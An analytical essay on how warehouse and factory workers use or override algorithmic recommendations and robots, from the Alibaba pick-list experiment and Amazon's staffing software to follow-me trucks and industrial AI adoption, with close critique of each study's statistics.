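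It is also unclear whether the machine raised productivity or the distributor lowered it. Before the experiment, according to UCLA Anderson Review, pickers took printed lists from a pile on a table. Both arrangements in the experiment were therefore new, and no group kept using the pile. Pickers may have worked more slowly than usual because they suspected the distributor of giving friends the easy lists. The result is therefore not good evidence that buying scanners would raise productivity by 17.9% in a warehouse where people already take the next list from a pile.

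### Fifty pickers and fifteen days

The researchers recorded 4,486 completed lists, but the number of pickers matters more for judging whether the result could be due to chance. A fast picker is fast on nearly every list, so 90 lists from one person are much less informative than one list from each of 90 people. If pickers' usual speeds have a standard deviation of 20% of the average, then with 25 people in each group, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points. A measured gain of 17.9% would then be compatible with a true gain of anywhere from about 7% to 29%. Adjusting for workers' characteristics may narrow that range. A second field experiment with different warehouse workers produced similar results, so the gain is less likely to be due to how the 50 pickers happened to be divided.

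The effect lasted beyond each picker's first day, so initial curiosity about the scanner can't fully explain it. The experiment's fifteen days were too short to show what would happen after a picker had a run of heavy lists, or after a rumour spread that the software favoured the night shift. The fairness ratings come from 108 daily questionnaires, about two per picker, so they show little about how opinions changed over time.

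Bai and colleagues also ran online experiments that asked people in the United States about the two ways of assigning work. In one, more than 200 participants imagined being warehouse pickers. They too judged the algorithm to be fairer, which suggests that the attitude is not limited to one Chinese warehouse. But they did no picking, so the experiment adds no evidence on productivity.

Telling people that software is involved can also make them less productive. In a field experiment, *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* found evidence that AI performance feedback can raise productivity because its quality is higher, but that employees may think less of it and become less productive once they learn that it comes from AI. People may have less reason to resent a machine for a pick list, which only assigns the next task, than for feedback, which judges their work. This fits Cheon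 and Erickson's interviews at Amazon, where workers objected to software that recorded their performance, often inaccurately. But those workers also found their managers unpredictable, and a similar worry about people may be why Alibaba's pickers preferred the machine.

The same rule assigned the lists in both groups, so the large gap in fairness ratings cannot reflect a difference in how fairly the work was shared out. Preferring the machine could still be reasonable for a picker who had seen a supervisor favour friends, since the machine did not take friendships into account. But any suspicion that this distributor played favourites was mistaken, and the pickers who trusted the machine had no way of checking it. If the algorithm had sent the heaviest lists to the same five people every day, its fairness ratings might have been just as high at first. McGill Delve likewise attributes the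 effect to the workers' belief that the process was fair, whether or not the outcomes were any fairer.

### When buyers overruled the stock software

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha measured whether overriding software made or lost money, in an experiment described in George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). They worked with a retailer of replacement car parts, whose merchants decide what its stores should stock. Like packers and pickers, merchants can override software. For example, if it recommends that certain stores stop selling a part, a merchant can decide to keep it.

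For each part, the researchers randomly assigned some stores to follow the software and others to follow the merchant, which gave them a comparison that ordinary override logs lack. If a part earned more in the stores that kept it than in the stores that followed the software's advice to remove it, the merchant was right to override.

Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised profits on newer parts, whose sales were still growing, but lowered them on mature and declining parts. A likely reason is that the software had little sales history for the newer parts, while a merchant might know that a popular car model was about to reach the age when its brakes wear out. For older parts, the software had years of sales data, and merchants may have been reluctant to drop former bestsellers.

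In one of Kesavan and Kushwaha's supplementary analyses, covering 4,320 parts, merchants' overrides of the software gained on average nearly four times as much on a growing part as they lost on a mature part, and about two and a half times as much as they lost on a declining one. Merchants still lost money overall because growing parts made up only about 6% to 15% of the cases, if the averages in that analysis are combined. A retailer could keep most of the benefit by letting merchants override the software only on growing parts.

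This rule is easier to apply than general advice to use good judgement, because a company can see from its records which parts have growing sales. It also doesn't rely on merchants to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, which they may be bad at. However, the 5.77% figure comes from one retailer using one piece of software, and better forecasts for new products would reduce the value of overriding the software.

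Other evidence from retailers supports the idea that people help most where the data are poor. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts when they overrode the model because historical data were scarce or conditions were uncertain. They made forecasts worse when they were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study in which managers' overrides improved stocking decisions for parts with volatile demand.

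This result is only weak evidence that managers are good at choosing when to override, although FM magazine interprets it that way. The odds of an override were only 5.71% higher for parts with volatile demand. If managers overrode 20% of recommendations on stable parts, they would have overridden about 21% on volatile ones. They may have done well on the volatile parts they chose, but they hardly concentrated their overrides on volatile parts, where overriding was most useful.

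Some overrides seem to come from habit rather than knowledge. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on automatic reordering, found that store managers constantly put off orders when the software recommended them and rushed to order when it did not. They also tended to inflate the quantities. A manager might have a good reason to delay a particular order, such as a full stockroom, but special knowledge seems unlikely to explain delaying orders as a general practice.

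### What software should learn from an override

The stock experiment shows what could go wrong if another company copied Alibaba's method without first measuring the value of overrides. If the car-parts retailer trained a model to predict which recommendations its merchants would reject, and then stopped issuing those recommendations, the override rate would fall sharply. The merchants might say the software had become more sensible. But the stores would keep selling the same old parts and would not recover most of the lost profit.

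The method suits packing because the software is usually designed for the same goal the packer has, shipping the order, and much of the harm from switching boxes is lost time. Recommending box 4 at the start saves that time if the packer would have ended up using it anyway. But if a merchant would have kept an unprofitable part anyway, recommending that the store keep it saves only the time the merchant would have spent rejecting the advice. A company can find out which situation it is in by randomising some disputed decisions, as Kesavan and Kushwaha did.

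A lower override rate also doesn't mean that people have become better judges of the software. A packer who used to reject a third of difficult instructions and now rejects a quarter may be as good as before at spotting a bad one, but sees fewer instructions that are difficult to carry out. Similarly, Alibaba's pickers could work faster for a machine they considered fair without learning anything about how it assigned the lists.

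Some of the software's mistakes are easier for workers to notice than others. A packer told to use a box that is too small finds out when the items don't fit. A box that is too large causes the packer no trouble, so software that tends to choose oversized boxes could waste cardboard for months with very few overrides. An unfair pick list is even harder to recognise, because each picker sees only their own list.

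## Company records of people overriding live systems

Amazon has spent more than a decade shifting decisions about who works where from warehouse managers to software. At one warehouse in 2019, and at several in 2026, managers thought they could do better than the software, but Amazon wanted them to follow it. A delivery company in New York has much larger records of workers who were free to ignore its recommendations. Neither company's records come from an experiment, so it is harder than it was for the car-parts merchants to tell whether people were right to override the advice.

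### AutoFlow at Kent in 2019

At Amazon's warehouse in Kent, near Seattle, robots bring shelves to people at fixed stations. The warehouse had 3,500 workers and 110 salaried managers when Bloomberg Businessweek described it in 2021. Managers used to rely on a spreadsheet and their own judgement to decide how many people each station needed. From about 2014, Amazon brought its spreadsheet experts to Seattle, where software engineers turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. Early versions recommended assigning half a person to one station and half to another.

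In spring 2019, executives told Kent's managers to rely on AutoFlow, which updated its recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could step in if they saw a problem, but executives mostly wanted them to leave the software alone. Evan Shobe, who ran the shipping department, recalled being told to "let the train run into the wall" so that others could learn from the failure. Shobe thought his team would have done better than the software and found the order hard to accept.

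At first, AutoFlow overreacted to modest changes in demand, wasting time by moving people to new stations and then back a couple of hours later. It later improved, and Amazon replaced the troubleshooter at each warehouse with an office in Arizona, where staff can watch several warehouses at once.

There is a good argument for letting AutoFlow fail, because if a manager quietly corrects a bad recommendation, the engineers may never learn that there was anything to fix. But Bloomberg Businessweek gives no output figures from before or after the order, and Shobe had become the warehouse's general manager by the time of the interview. The account is reasonable evidence that AutoFlow improved after its first months, but it is unknown whether it ever became better than Shobe's team.

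### The staffing pilot of 2026

In June 2026, Business Insider reported on newer Amazon software called Full Facility Load Balancing, citing internal planning documents. The software forecasts package volumes, recalculates staffing needs about every three minutes and recommends moving people between jobs, according to AI Brief's *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026). It updates about 200 times over a ten-hour shift, compared with 40 for AutoFlow. The pilot focuses on loading packages into outbound carts. Amazon aimed to extend the software within the year to every North American fulfilment centre with robots, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026).

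The documents projected savings of $193 million and nearly 7 million hours of labour a year. That is about $28 an hour, so the projected savings seem to be mostly the cost of those hours. Seven million hours is a year's work for about 3,500 full-time employees, as many as worked at Kent. Amazon would save the money only if it then paid for fewer hours or used the freed hours for work it would otherwise have paid for. The company called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models, not measured productivity.

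A month later, Business Insider reported that managers were getting round the staffing software, based on more documents and some Slack messages it had obtained. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the report in detail in *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026). Some warehouses put more people on a job than the software recommended, altered time records to hide hours or exploited loopholes in the rules. Soon after Amazon first tested limits on how far managers could depart from a recommendation, one manager asked for the limits to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager agreed within minutes to suspend them.

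Amazon's planners concluded that manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best model's recommendations. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," according to a planning document quoted by Shopifreaks. The planners also listed fewer manual staffing changes as a measure of success, but blocking overrides would meet that target even if the warehouses ran worse.

Amazon rejected the report's premise. It said it was testing the software at a small number of US warehouses. Managers still made the final staffing decisions, it said, and the software only gave them better information. The company also said some of the quoted remarks came from an early planning document, and the messages came from a few managers in a channel for feedback on the pilot.

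This is a fair warning against assuming that the problems were widespread, since a feedback channel for a pilot will attract complaints and no account of the report gives the number of overrides. But Amazon's reply covers the pilot as it stood, not the next steps planned in the documents. The manager who asked for enforcement to stop had also, at least briefly, lost some of the control that Amazon said managers kept.

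Another Amazon tool already supports labour planning at more than 100 North American sorting centres. Kamnani's profile in *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics* describes the goal as fully autonomous, "hands-off-the-wheel" planning.

### Why managers departed from the recommendations

Managers gave varied reasons for the overrides, though BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* attributes the overrides to a lack of trust. Some managers complained of faults. For example, some workers could not receive new tasks while different systems synchronised. One manager blamed automatic staffing changes for packages that kept circulating through the warehouse instead of being dealt with the first time. Managers also said that the software took people away from urgent work and stopped managers from reassigning idle workers.

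Others thought they had information the software lacked. One asked whether it took into account that a tall, heavily built worker was far better at a particular job than a small 67-year-old colleague. This could be useful local knowledge or prejudice about age and size. Amazon could check by comparing the two workers' output on that job, though Cheon and Erickson's interviews suggest that its productivity records need checking too.

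Another complaint was that the software overreacted to brief slowdowns by recommending staff cuts. AutoFlow had made a similar mistake in its early days at Kent. Frequent updates make this mistake more likely. Suppose packages arrive independently at an average of 100 a minute, and one person can handle ten in three minutes. In three minutes, 300 packages arrive on average, give or take about 17 (the square root of 300), which is almost two people's work. Over 15 minutes, the variation is about 39 packages, which is less than the 50 one person can handle in that time. Software that responded only to the latest three minutes would therefore keep moving people because of random variation. Amazon's software also uses forecasts, which may smooth out some of this variation, and a rule against moves that take more time than they save would prevent more of the unnecessary moves.

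Some managers wanted to keep more people in their own area to protect its productivity. Suppose that moving one person from packing to loading would delay 60 packages an hour in packing but prevent 90 delays in loading. The move would help the warehouse overall but worsen the packing manager's figures, so the manager would have a reason to override the software even if both the manager and Amazon agreed that its forecast was right. This differs from both kinds of departure that Sun and colleagues describe among Alibaba's packers. Amazon would have to judge managers by the whole building's results, because better data or an easier instruction would not fix the problem.

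Even a complete log would be hard to interpret when the software updates every three minutes. If it repeats a recommendation until somebody follows it, a manager who wants to keep one person at packing for an hour could generate 20 overrides from a single disagreement.

### Recommendations that nobody tried

According to one Amazon document, nobody could really measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers were required to follow it. This argument is much stronger for staffing plans than for forecasts. When a manager overrides a staffing plan, Amazon can't see how the plan would have worked. A forecast can be checked without enforcement, because if the software predicts 6,000 packages in the next hour and 5,000 arrive, it was wrong however the manager assigned staff.

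Comparing shifts on which managers followed the software with shifts on which they overrode it wouldn't show whether overriding helped. Suppose managers follow the software on 80 calm shifts, when the warehouse handles 100 packages per hour of labour, and override it on 20 hectic shifts, when the warehouse handles 90. Overriding appears to reduce productivity by 10%, but the records don't show what the software's plan would have achieved on the hectic shifts. If it would have achieved 84 packages per hour of labour, the overrides raised productivity by six. If it would have achieved 94, they lowered it by four.

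If Amazon enforced every recommendation, it could see how the warehouse runs on the software's plans but not how it would have run on the managers' plans. Comparing the results with the previous month's would mix the effect of enforcement with changes in orders and staff. Amazon would also stop hearing about late trucks or broken conveyors from the people closest to them, unless it gave them another way to report such problems. Managers who can never change a plan may eventually stop checking it.

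Factories would face similar gaps in their records. A production schedule is like a staffing plan, since a factory can run tonight's jobs in only one order and can't find out how another order would have worked. Maintenance alerts are hard to check when people follow them. If a technician replaces a bearing because software warned it would fail, nobody finds out how long it would have lasted, whereas a bearing left in place either fails or keeps running. The factory can recover some of the missing evidence by examining the old bearing for wear. Otherwise, it would be judging the alerts only by the ones technicians ignored, which were probably the least convincing.

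### A trial of enforcement

Amazon could settle much of the argument by randomly choosing the shifts on which managers must follow the software's plan and those on which they may change it. Each random choice should apply to a whole building, because moving a person from packing to loading affects both. At the start of every shift, managers would mark the parts of the plan they wanted to change and give their reasons. The software would show whether the plan was binding only after they had done this, because managers who already knew they couldn't change the plan would have little reason to record objections.

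Comparing results between the two kinds of shift would show whether managers' freedom to override helps or hurts overall, and comparing them by managers' reasons for objecting would show when it helps. If that freedom improved the building's results when managers objected because of an urgent backlog, but worsened them when managers wanted spare people, Amazon could allow overrides for backlogs and refuse those for spare people. Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment with car parts supported a similar rule for growing and declining products. The comparison by reason would be easiest to interpret for the opening plan, because later recommendations depend on what has already happened during the shift.

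Managers would need to be able to override any plan that looked dangerous. The analysis should still count the shifts in which they did so in their randomly assigned group, because removing them would make enforcement look better than it was.

If productivity typically varies by 8% from shift to shift, Amazon would need about 250 shifts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a 2% difference. Ten warehouses with two shifts a day could complete the trial in 25 days. The trial would take longer if unfinished packages from one shift were carried into the next, since Amazon would then have to assign several days at a time. Amazon would also have to count late packages as well as labour, so that leaving work undone would not make a plan look more productive. It should calculate hours from door entry records, because some managers had altered the time records. A trial of a few weeks could not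 show whether managers gradually lose skills under enforcement, or whether injuries increase.

Companies have run experiments on similar questions during normal business. For example, *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a field experiment on people and AI making forecasts in retail.

Amazon could also let managers supply information without letting them set the numbers. The patent application *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* (2025) describes such a method for forecasting demand. A person tells the software about an event it does not know about, and the software estimates the effect and adjusts its forecast. In a warehouse, a manager might report that two trucks will arrive together at four o'clock and leave the software to work out how many people to move. *Using Automation as a Tool in Forecasting*, from the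 University of Arkansas, describes Human-Guided Learning, a technique that Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen developed and tested because they consider human judgement essential even as forecasting models improve. Neither method would help when the manager wants to keep spare staff.

### Experienced delivery workers and recommended orders

People also change how they use recommendations as they learn a job. *Learning on the Go* (Jiang and Sinchaisri, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million orders that 5,292 gig workers completed for a retail delivery company in New York City between November 2022 and October 2023. The company pays workers by the order to collect goods from shops and deliver them to customers. Its app shows recommended orders in one tab and other available orders in another, and workers can choose from either.

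For each order a worker accepted, the researchers listed every order available to that worker in the previous hour. They then estimated how much a recommendation increased the chance that the worker would choose an order, after allowing for features such as pay and distance. This is more informative than counting accepted recommendations, since a worker may take a recommended order purely for the money.

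Among people who completed at least 129 orders, recommendations strongly influenced choices during roughly the first 50. From the 54th order on, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. These experienced workers seem to have chosen much as they would have without the recommendation label. Jiang and Sinchaisri describe this as deviating from the recommendations, but the workers weren't avoiding recommended orders.

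Turnover does not seem to explain the decline in the influence of recommendations, even though half of all the workers completed 28 orders or fewer. The decline also appeared among workers who stayed a long time. People who left after 13 to 128 orders had followed recommendations less in their early orders than those who stayed longer, so their departure should have raised the average influence of recommendations among the remaining workers.

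Skill is a more plausible explanation, since newcomers' on-time deliveries improved over roughly their first 350 orders. The gains were small when the researchers compared each worker with their own earlier record at the same shop and accounted for traffic, weather and order type. After another 100 orders at a shop, workers were about 0.6 percentage points more likely to deliver on time and picked about 0.9 more items per hour. They may have improved by learning where the shops kept things, and the results don't show that they did better because they stopped paying attention to recommendations.

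Workers' preferences could matter just as much. The company bases its recommendations partly on demand and the worker's past performance, while a worker may want the most pay for the least effort. Long-stayers strongly favoured shops they already knew. They might have been faster there or just found the work less stressful, but the study did not measure stress or pay relative to effort. The company could learn more by randomly varying which suitable orders it recommends and comparing workers' hourly earnings. If recommendations raised the earnings of newcomers but not of experienced workers, the experienced workers had probably learned to find good orders themselves.

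Experienced workers did not reject algorithms in general. The company's software also combines pairs of orders into bundles, which a worker must accept or leave as a whole. Bundles made up more than half of the orders that long-stayers completed, a larger share than among people who left sooner. Those who left after 13 to 128 orders were more likely to combine orders themselves. Long-stayers may have found that the software's bundles saved effort, but about 60% of all orders came in bundles, so they may also have been accepting what was available.

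## Productivity records from robot deployments

Warehouses that give new vehicles to some of their pickers can measure the effect using records they already keep, because every scan logs the time, place and worker's number. Surveys of manufacturers cover many more businesses over much longer periods, but they record little about how people worked with robots. Savings that look large on a single pick tend to shrink, or to take years to appear, when researchers study a whole factory or firm.

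### A truck that follows the picker

In many retail warehouses, a picker rides a motorised truck to a shelf, gets off to load cases, then gets back on and rides a few metres to the next shelf. Koreis and colleagues studied a retailer's pilot of a truck that drives itself along the aisle as the picker walks, which avoids much of the getting on and off. They analysed 2,086,260 visits to storage locations during normal operations, of which 57,239 (2.7%) were made with the new truck.

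The new truck cut picking time by up to 33.57%, but the saving was smaller for heavy products, long distances and dense picks. This is likely because the truck saves only the time spent steering and climbing on and off. It can't lift a heavy case, and over a long distance a picker would probably ride either truck. Where picks are very close together, someone with an ordinary truck may already park it and walk between them.

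In *Side by Side or "Get Out of My Way!"*, Koreis and Klumpp (2026) studied what happens when old and new trucks share an aisle. Their data cover one aisle of a German retailer's warehouse from February to September 2023, where 205 pickers made 490,398 picks, 19.4% of them with one of the pilot's four new trucks. The researchers call these trucks AGVs, although they follow a person rather than a set route. Each truck tracks its picker from up to 15 metres away and stops or steers round obstacles, but the picker still has to drive it between aisles.

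A pick took 17.7 seconds on average, measured from the end of one pick to the end of the next. After adjusting for weight, distance, the number of products and other differences, Koreis and Klumpp found that the new trucks cut this time by about 30% when nobody was in the way. A picker who needs 30% less time per pick can make about 43% more picks an hour (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43) if the rest of the job doesn't hold them up.

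### Faster trucks or faster pickers

The retailer did not assign the new trucks at random, and Koreis and Klumpp warn that more adaptable pickers may have received them. If those pickers already took 10% less time than their colleagues, a true time saving of 22% would look like 30% in a simple comparison (0.90 × 0.78 = 0.70). The main statistical model includes a separate baseline speed for each picker, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

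Koreis and Klumpp also ran a fixed-effects model, which compares each picker only with themselves. Its table implies a saving of about 19%. However, the estimates for the new truck and their margins of error match those from an ordinary regression to the third decimal place in all three versions of the model, while the estimates for crowding differ. Two different methods are unlikely to agree so closely on only one row, so one of the tables may contain a copying error. The 19% is therefore a reasonable lower estimate from a simpler model, but not good evidence of how much the same person speeds up after changing trucks.

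On an 18-second pick, the two estimates amount to savings of about 5.5 and 3.5 seconds. The researchers dropped every pick that took more than 90 seconds, because gaps that long usually meant a break or a technical problem. Excluding breaks is sensible, but the cutoff also means that both estimates leave out some of the time a faulty truck would waste, for example if it lost track of its picker for two minutes.

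Having the same pickers alternate between the two trucks, as Koreis and Klumpp suggest for future research, would answer most of these questions. The warehouse could do this within its normal rota and should count stoppages as well as picks.

*Order Picking Performance in Manual and Semi-Automated Systems*, Koreis's 2026 dissertation covering the staged introduction of semi-automated trucks, found that pickers got faster with experience on both manual and semi-automated trucks. Learning curves were flatter and performance more variable on the semi-automated ones, so an early comparison could overstate the lasting gain. Suppose a beginner needs 20 seconds per pick with a manual truck and 14 with a semi-automated one. If practice cuts the first time by 20% and the second by 10%, the saving falls from 30% to about 21%. The flatter curve isn't necessarily a fault, since the semi-automated truck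 may take over steering that pickers used to spend months learning.

The dissertation also links the new vehicles to a higher physiological workload, as one would expect when pickers walk the aisle instead of riding and lift more cases an hour. The faster pace could affect injuries, which the picking records do not cover.

### When an aisle has too many trucks

In 37% of picks in the German warehouse, another picker was working ahead at the same location or the one next to it. This lengthened the pick by 10.3% for people with old trucks and 6.5% for people with new ones. A picker further along the same side of the aisle lengthened it by 6.3% and 4.1%, respectively.

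A picker with an old truck has to wait behind an obstruction, steer round it or carry the goods back to the truck. With a new truck, the picker can walk ahead and collect the goods, and the truck catches up once the way is clear. Koreis and Klumpp emphasise this benefit, but at the average level of crowding it only raises the saving from 30% to about 32%.

Adding more of the trucks may undo the saving. *We belong together* (Klumpp, 2025) covers 140,991 visits in one aisle during the same pilot. As the share of pickers with the new trucks grew, picking time first fell and then rose. Koreis and Klumpp cite related work that found the trucks eased crowding when fewer than 20% of the pickers in an aisle used them, but created bottlenecks at high densities because they move so rigidly. A manager therefore can't estimate the saving from a larger fleet by scaling up the result of a pilot with four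 trucks.

The financial case depends heavily on such details. Koreis and Klumpp estimate that a truck costing €25,000 would pay for itself in 28 or 29 months at the German warehouse's wage of about €17.65 an hour, and in about 60 months at Spain's minimum wage. They apply the saving to a whole 7.5-hour shift, although they measured it only on picks within an aisle. With the lower estimate of the saving, the German payback period would be about 43 months, or about 64 months if pickers also spent only two-thirds of the shift picking. Using each truck on two shifts a day would halve all these periods.

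### Choosing a robot in a simulation

A warehouse with AMRs also has to decide whether each picker should stay with one robot. *Picking the best bot* (Ghorashi Khalilabadi, Roy and de Koster, 2025) compares two policies. Under the "system-directed" policy, a picker completes an order with a single robot. Under the "swarm" policy, the picker switches between robots while picking, so several people may contribute to one order.

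This comparison uses a mathematical model and simulation, with no records of real pickers. The researchers evaluated more than 12,000 scenarios, according to *Finding the Best Ways for Humans and Robots to Work Together Requires* (2026), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. Swarming usually completed more orders, and its advantage grew as robots became faster or more numerous relative to people. Fixed pairs did better when robots and people moved at similar speeds, orders were large and robots were scarce.

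A picker who can serve any robot can stay in one part of the warehouse while the robots cover the long distances. This helps most when the robots are quick and another is usually nearby. Switching between robots saves less walking when orders are large, because the picker already has plenty to collect along one route.

The result can help in choosing which policy to try, but a live trial is needed to measure the gain. A picker who keeps changing robots might put an item in the wrong robot's bin or lose time looking for the next robot. Crowding could also slow the work, as it did in the German aisle when there were too many vehicles. INFORMS adds that some smaller warehouses may not be able to afford enough robots to get the full benefit of swarming.

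### Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots

Firms that buy robots tend to be doing well already, so comparing their output with that of other firms would overstate the robots' effect. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) examined this using a survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers a year from 1990 to 2016. Its main sample has 4,446 firms that had no robots when they joined the survey, 644 of which adopted them later. The adopters were larger and more productive than other firms even before they had robots.

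Koch and colleagues estimated each firm's chance of adopting robots from its previous year's sales, growth, productivity, exports and other characteristics, and gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled adopters. They then compared how much the two groups changed, so that a firm's existing lead did not count as an effect of its robots.

Output at firms that adopted robots rose by 20% to 25% within four years relative to similar firms, and their employment rose by about 10%. Output per worker therefore grew by roughly 9% to 14% (1.20 or 1.25 divided by 1.10). The effect on total factor productivity, which compares output with all the labour, machinery and materials a firm uses, was positive but small, and appeared only among exporters.

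The method can't adjust for things the survey did not record. For example, a firm that has just won a large contract may buy robots to fulfil it, but its output would have grown anyway. Firms also invested more in machinery in the years before they adopted robots and introduced new ways of organising work afterwards, so the estimates reflect these changes as well as the robots.

Competition further complicates the comparison because robot adoption also affects firms without robots. Koch and colleagues estimate that when firms with robots account for half of an industry's sales, the others lose 10% of their jobs. Suppose an adopter's output rises from 100 to 115, partly by taking customers from a rival whose output falls from 100 to 90. Comparing the two changes gives an effect of 25 points, although the adopter gained only 15. The comparison correctly measures the adopter's gain relative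 to its rival, but the same growth shouldn't be expected if every firm bought robots.

Of the 644 firms that adopted robots, 177 later stopped using them, and smaller firms were somewhat more likely to stop. The survey recorded only whether a firm used robots, so it does not show whether the machines broke down, there was no longer enough work for them, or employees never adapted to them. It also does not show whether anyone shared a workspace with a robot, and for much of the period most industrial robots worked behind fences.

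### Early losses from AI in US factories

American data on AI show a more difficult start. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to ask manufacturers about AI in scheduling, quality control, maintenance, forecasting and other functions, and about technologies such as machine vision and automated guided vehicles. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021. The survey came before the spread of large language models, so the results mostly concern software that predicts or classifies.

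Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after adjusting for plant size, other digital technology and many other characteristics. If better plants adopt AI first, that should make AI look more beneficial than it is, so a negative result is harder to dismiss than a positive one would be. But some plants may adopt AI because they are in trouble, which would bias the result against AI.

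McElheran and colleagues therefore also used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether a plant adopts AI but has no other effect on its productivity. They used whether a shortage of AI skills had held back the plant's adoption of AI. They estimated a productivity loss of about 44%, which they attribute only to marginal plants, those that would adopt AI or not depending on whether the skills were available. Plants that would have adopted AI anyway may have lost much less.

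The direction of this result is more believable than its large size, especially as the simpler comparison also shows a loss. In its simplest form, the method divides a difference in productivity by a difference in adoption. For example, if plants with enough AI skills were 5 percentage points more likely to adopt AI and 2.2% less productive, the estimated loss from adoption would be 44% (2.2% divided by 0.05). With these numbers, the method would magnify any other link between AI skills and productivity twentyfold.

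The plants' other records suggest where the losses came from. Plants using AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most productivity, and about half of that loss was associated with dropping structured management practices, such as regular reviews of performance and routines for tracing the causes of problems. McElheran and colleagues give the example of a car plant where workers wrote problems on whiteboards for engineers to follow up. A factory that drops such a routine when it installs AI may lose information that the software can't collect. Amazon might lose such information too if it stopped its managers from changing staffing plans.

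Plants that adopted AI early grew faster afterwards, on average. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, the same difference in AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over four years in which employment in the sector fell by 1.5%. These figures cover only businesses that survived, so they overstate the recovery if the adopters with the heaviest losses closed. Even so, a manager who judged an AI system on its first year might abandon one that would have brought gains later.

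A factory can become less productive even when one of its tasks gets faster. Suppose a warehouse can pick 100 orders an hour and pack 110. If new trucks raise picking by 43%, to 143 orders an hour, the warehouse can still pack only 110, so its output rises by 10%. If the pickers keep going, 33 more picked orders pile up in front of the packers every hour, like the half-finished goods in the American factories. The pile disappears once managers move people from picking to packing, which takes time and may require training.

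### Humanoid robots on car lines

Humanoid robots have a more limited record than trucks or robot arms, and most of the figures come from the companies involved. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a humanoid built by Figure AI positioned sheet-metal parts for welding. According to BMW, it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. That is about 72 parts an hour and three per car.

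Those totals are good evidence that a humanoid can do one repetitive job on a real production line for months. To judge its productivity, a manager would also need to know how often somebody stepped in, how much time technicians spent on the robot and how an ordinary robot arm would have done. Factories have long used arms bolted to the floor to load the same few parts into the same fixture. A humanoid's advantage would be moving to a different job without much rebuilding, which a total from one job can't measure.

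Picking and packing involves more variety. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind described a proof of concept in which a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This is impressive for a general-purpose robot, but the failures would still keep a person nearby busy. At an illustrative 60 picks an hour, a 4% failure rate would mean one failure every 25 minutes, or about 19 in an eight-hour shift. If each order had five parts and failures were independent, only 82% of orders would be picked without a failure (0.96⁵).

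How much work a robot's failure creates depends on what goes wrong. If the robot fails to grip a part, the part stays in its tray and the robot may be able to try again. A dropped part could stop the robot until somebody picks it up. A wrong part in a closed box may create the most work, because nobody nearby has any reason to check the box.

If each failure takes a person two minutes, one robot needs about five minutes of help an hour. Ten robots need 48 minutes, but they would often have to wait for a single attendant because failures don't arrive at regular intervals. While the attendant deals with one robot, there is about an even chance that at least one of the other nine will fail. Someone who also has their own work would find 2.4 interruptions an hour from one robot disruptive, even if each was short.

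Frequent failures at least keep people's expectations realistic. Anyone who sees 19 failures a shift will soon learn which parts the robot handles badly. If the success rate rose to 99.9%, the robot would fail about once every 17 hours, or roughly every other shift. Output would be far better, but the person working beside the robot would get as little practice as an inspector looking for one bad circuit board in a thousand.

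### Why vendors report doubled output

Companies that sell warehouse robots often announce much larger gains than researchers measure. Automated Warehouse's *LogisALL doubles productivity in trial with Floatic picking robots* describes a trial at a South Korean fulfilment centre. Picking ten orders by hand took more than 20 minutes, while one worker with three Floatic robots picked them in less than 10. The figures come from Floatic and the logistics company LogisALL, which planned to sell the system together.

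Part of the contrast with research comes from the units, because researchers often report the time saved per pick and vendors often report the increase in output. The last column of the table converts time saved into increased output. The table includes an experiment from *Design of human-robot collaborative hybrid order picking* in which people picked with and without AMRs.

| Source | Type of evidence | Less time | More output per hour of picking |
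|---|---|---|---|
| Koreis and Klumpp, main model | Live records | 30% | 43% |
| Koreis and Klumpp, simpler model | Live records | 19% | 24% |
| Koreis and colleagues, best conditions | Live records | 34% | 51% |
| *Design of human-robot collaborative hybrid order picking*, older group | Experiment | 24% | 31% |
| *Design of human-robot collaborative hybrid order picking*, younger group | Experiment | 29% | 42% |
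| Automated Warehouse | Company trial | Over 50% | Over 100% |

Even after the conversion, the South Korean trial shows a much larger gain than the German one, and the baseline may explain some of the difference. The German pickers already had motorised trucks, so the new ones could save only part of their effort. Gains from robots will be larger when the comparison is with a person pushing a cart along a poorly planned route. That comparison is fair for a warehouse that still works that way, but gains should be smaller in one that already has good routes and powered trucks.

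LogisALL also introduced customised packaging along with the robots, and its manager credited the result to the combination. If better packaging alone had cut the time for ten orders from 20 minutes to 16, and the robots had then cut it to 10, the packaging would have raised output by 25% and the robots by a further 60%, doubling it overall. In that case, a warehouse that bought only the robots would get less than double the output, while one that changed only its packaging would get a quarter more output for much less money.

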